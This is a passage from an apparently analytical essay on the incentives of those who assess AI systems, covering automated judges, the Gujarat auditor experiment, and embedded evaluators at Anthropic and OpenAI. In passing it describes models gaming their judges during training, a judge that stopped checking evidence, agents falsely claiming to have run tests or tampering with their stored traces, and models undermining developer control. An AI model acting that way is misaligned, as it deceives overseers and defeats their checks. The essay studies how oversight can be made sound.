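They also prove a limit on how much shared information anyone can be sure of finding in a given number of pairs without knowing how responses are distributed. For the most common measure of information, this limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, whereas for their measure it comes close to the maximum after a few pairs. This is a reason to prefer their measure, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI model will recognise the pairs correctly.

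In tests, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, translated texts, summarised documents and reviewed scientific papers in about 30 ways, some faithful and some careless or misleading. The same-source score clearly separated good work from bad in all ten datasets. Robertson and Koyejo also asked the same model which response was better. Its answers clearly separated good work from bad in nine datasets when it could see the source, and in four when it couldn't. Without the source, it preferred the bad work on average in three datasets.

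Single pairs were harder to tell apart. A pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response 73% of the time on average, but only 54% of the time for scientific reviews. The researchers also disguised summaries of Reddit posts with odd capital letters, tags and padding. The same-source score then ranked 71–76% of comparisons correctly, compared with 54–67% for quality ratings made with access to the source.

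### How far a reward resembles pay

A human reviewer can read a payment rule and plan around it, and training can produce similar behaviour in a model by reinforcing whatever has scored well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against an ordinary judge received increasingly high scores from it, while their ratings from a stronger judge eventually fell. But a model can learn only from the outputs it happens to produce, so a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will lead dishonest models to that equilibrium.

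Rewarding a model also costs nothing, which avoids some of the main obstacles to paying people well. A developer can penalise a model for each miss without worrying that it will refuse the job, and doesn't need a huge bonus to make rare errors worth finding. In the training method that Wang and colleagues used, multiplying every reward by a thousand would have no effect on training, because the method rescales rewards within each group.

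However, a judge may not work carefully even if its reward does not penalise effort. Wang and colleagues' judge stopped checking evidence under such a reward. Unlike people, who skim to save time, it may have stopped because the reward did nothing to maintain the habit.

Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because the models are trained on much of the same text. Suppose two of the three models in the log file example wrongly answer that the command only copied the file. The judge might give that claim a probability of 30% unaided, 60% after reading the other mistaken model's answer, and 15% after reading the correct answer. When a mistaken model is the target, the other mistaken model scores 0.69 and the correct model scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues found similar patterns with participants from three model families, but models from different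 families can still make the same mistake.

An informative answer may be false even without a shared mistake. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their method measures the information that responses share, not their correctness. News summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, presumably because they kept many details from the article, while summaries written by people scored 0.64. Careless reviews of scientific papers scored 0.89, higher than real reviewers' reports, which scored 0.82.

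In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. They recommend trying several judge models on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The method is designed to work without known answers, but a developer who followed this advice would still need some. For traces, these could come from planted cases.

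## Assessors chosen or paid by the developer they assess

A developer can train or replace its automated judges as it likes, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. But the developer usually chooses who gives it. The developer also controls what the assessor sees, sometimes pays for the assessment, and can decline to work with the same people again.

### How a harsh verdict costs the assessor

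Suppose an assessor finds a serious problem with a developer's agents. Publishing it raises the chance of losing the developer's future work by *r*, and that work is worth *V*. Leaving it out keeps the developer happy, but there is a chance *d* that the omission comes to light and costs the assessor *L* in reputation. An assessor who weighed only these things would publish when

*dL* > *rV*.

If future work from the developer is worth $1 million to the assessor, and publishing an unfavourable finding makes losing that work 30 percentage points more likely, publishing costs the assessor $300,000 on average. If leaving the finding out has a 5% chance of being discovered, the resulting damage to the assessor's reputation would have to exceed $6 million to outweigh that cost.

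For a nonprofit that takes no fee, *V* can be access to unreleased models and internal records, as METR's disclosure after the Hugging Face attack suggests.

A developer can also get a lenient verdict by choosing among assessors, even if all of them are honest. Suppose each of four assessors independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline agent. If the developer could first ask all four whether they would pass it, at least one would say yes 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice the developer might have only their past reports, but those also show which assessors tend to be strict.

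### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to submit regular environmental audits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some factories.

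They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of roughly equal size. Plants in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the treatment group, the experiment made four changes:

1. The organisers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. Independent staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
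4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The repeat measurements showed that, under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when about 59% were. If the 7% were all real violators, then about 52 of every 93 plants reported as within the limit, more than half, were actually over it.

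Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The reduction was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits.

### Which parts of the reform worked

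Duflo and colleagues assigned plants at random, so the package as a whole almost certainly caused the improvement. They can also largely rule out that the treatment group got more honest auditors, because some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied.

It is much harder to tell which rule caused the result, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began together, along with a fee high enough to cover careful work. No group of plants got central payment without repeat checks, for example, so an organisation that copied only the central pool could not count on the same result.

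The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so its effect is a little easier to isolate. But comparing the two years can't fully isolate it, because the bonus applied to the whole treatment group and auditors had by then had a year to learn that someone was repeating their measurements.

It also helped that a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the results, and that a regulator could punish plants that broke the limit. Assessors of AI agents often have neither advantage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, two honest assessors could examine the same evidence and disagree.

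### The assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The company says that evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold shares in the developer they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

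The six members of the METR team have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand the removal of information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

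METR is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms. The limits on redaction in those terms answer part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

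### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking at whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
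- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the developer risks losing that sale, as well as next year's access, if its report is harsh. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may limit this problem.

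Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's terms at Anthropic differ from those of the pilot in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its November report, but used Anthropic's models for free | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks |
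| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
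| How long it lasts | No fixed end, but Anthropic could revoke it | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to learn about. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce can therefore appeal to people above the staff it is assessing, but they are still within OpenAI's own structure.

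OpenAI has some leverage over Transluce while Transluce writes its first report, because the details of the fuller assessment planned for 2027 are still undecided. Transluce is partly protected because it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the first report is critical and the second assessment never happens, readers can judge whether the two are connected.

### Talking to employees

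OpenAI's terms seem most restrictive on interviews. Only two of the four assessors appear to have permission to talk to employees, Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

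Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour, but gives the company a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. An employee who knows that a monitor has been switched off for a month may be unwilling to say so once the company is involved.

Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which may be reasonable while it fixes a security hole, but a long delay can make a finding useless to someone deciding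 whether to rely on a model already on sale.

### When the evidence stays secret

Redactions can be acceptable. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the five redactions that Anthropic had made in its assessment of a report on sabotage risk. METR considered them reasonable, though it thought one needed a fuller label and found that another, labelled as intellectual property, was only commercially sensitive. It thought that disclosing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

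METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

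Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which covered much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks before the report came out. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. METR could still say that Anthropic had made redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted material.

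A committee of British MPs then asked for the missing material. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic accepted in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

The reason may be sound, and METR's conclusion was unflattering to a company that says it wants to slow the pace of AI development. But readers have to take the finding largely on METR's word. An error hidden in redacted evidence is unlikely to be found, so redaction lowers *d* in the condition above and weakens the deterrent against a careless or timid report.

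### Paying assessors from a common fund

A common fund would pay assessors with money that no single developer controls. Developers could pay into it according to their revenue or the computing power they use for training, or a government could finance it. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient report with a larger fee.

There is money to pay for embedded assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. If an embedded assessor cost $500,000 a year, including support, Anthropic's share of $200 million a year would pay for 400 of them. Whoever runs the fund would still have to decide how much checking is worth paying for, and smaller developers may struggle to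 pay a flat charge.

A more serious objection is that assessors depend on developers for access as well as money. METR and Transluce already refuse payment from the developers in these arrangements, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but neither can work without access. A fund can't supply that, because a developer could still turn away an assessor it dislikes even if somebody else were paying. Central funding would therefore most help commercial firms that now depend on fees. It would help nonprofits much less unless developers also had to give the fund's assessors access.

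### Assigning assessors at random

Random assignment removes the developer's power to choose its assessor. If a lottery assigns each job to one of three qualified assessors, each has a one in three chance of getting the next job, however harsh its last report. In the condition above, *r* falls to zero, so even a small risk of exposure is enough to favour honesty. The lottery also stops a developer from choosing the most lenient of several honest assessors.

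A developer would still want to screen people for security risks and conflicts of interest, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. But if it could reject anyone without giving a reason, it could keep rejecting names until the lottery picked the one it wanted, so an outside body would have to review its objections.

The main difficulty is that few people can do the work. Measuring a factory's emissions is a standard job, whereas Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have different specialities and tools. A lottery among all four might send experts in the internal workings of models to investigate a company's monitoring of agents. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so removing it from a draw because of personal ties could leave very few candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy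 chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A limited version is feasible now. The developer and an outside body could agree on a list of qualified assessors for each subject, and a lottery could choose among them, even if there were only two. New assessors would need time to learn a company's systems, so appointments should last longer than six weeks. A fixed term of two or three years that the developer can't cut short would protect an assessor, though the old pressure would return at the end of the term if the developer controlled renewal.

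### Repeating part of the work

In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. Similarly, a second team could reread a random sample of the AI agent traces behind an assessor's report. Rechecking works better for traces than for interviews or impressions of a company's culture, because a stored trace stays the same unless someone or the agent itself tampers with it.

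Having a second team repeat part of an assessment need not take much work. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of a similar assessment would take between five and six. The second team would have to choose the sample itself, because otherwise the first could prepare the parts it expected someone to check. The second team should also form its verdicts before seeing the first team's.

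Confidentiality is the harder problem, because a second team needs the same secrets as the first and every extra person increases the risk of a leak. If Anthropic won't show a parliamentary committee the full METR report, it may not welcome a rival assessor. The second team could work on the developer's premises and computers, as the first does, and publish only how often the two teams agreed. That would reveal very little about the models but still let the public see whether the first report was careful.

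Assessors can disagree even when they have all done good work. METR says that much of the redacted evidence in its November report had several plausible interpretations. Repeat checks, and any bonus based on them, should therefore start with narrow factual questions, such as whether an agent claimed to have run a test that it never ran. Judgements about how dangerous a model is could get a second opinion without affecting pay.

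### Making assessors liable

Liability would make an assessor pay damages if it carelessly passed a system that then caused harm. It resembles a deposit, except that the assessor pays nothing in advance and a court decides whether the work was careless. It would also apply to assessors who expect never to work for the same developer again and so have no future access to protect.

An assessor can lose no more than its assets. If an organisation with $50 million missed a fault that caused $1 billion in damage, the people harmed could recover at most a twentieth of their losses from it. Insurance could cover more, and an insurer might inspect the assessor's methods before setting a price. But insurers would struggle to price a risk with so little history, and small nonprofits might give up the work, which would make expertise even scarcer.

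Liability could also reduce access. A developer whose records may end up in court has a reason to show assessors less, and an assessor who sees less is more likely to miss something. Assessors would protect themselves by taking only safe cases or by filling their reports with caveats. A fairer rule would hold assessors responsible only for what they could reasonably have found with the access they had, and hold the developer responsible for evidence it withheld. Transluce's plan to publish the requests that developers refuse would help a court distinguish what an assessor missed from what a developer withheld.
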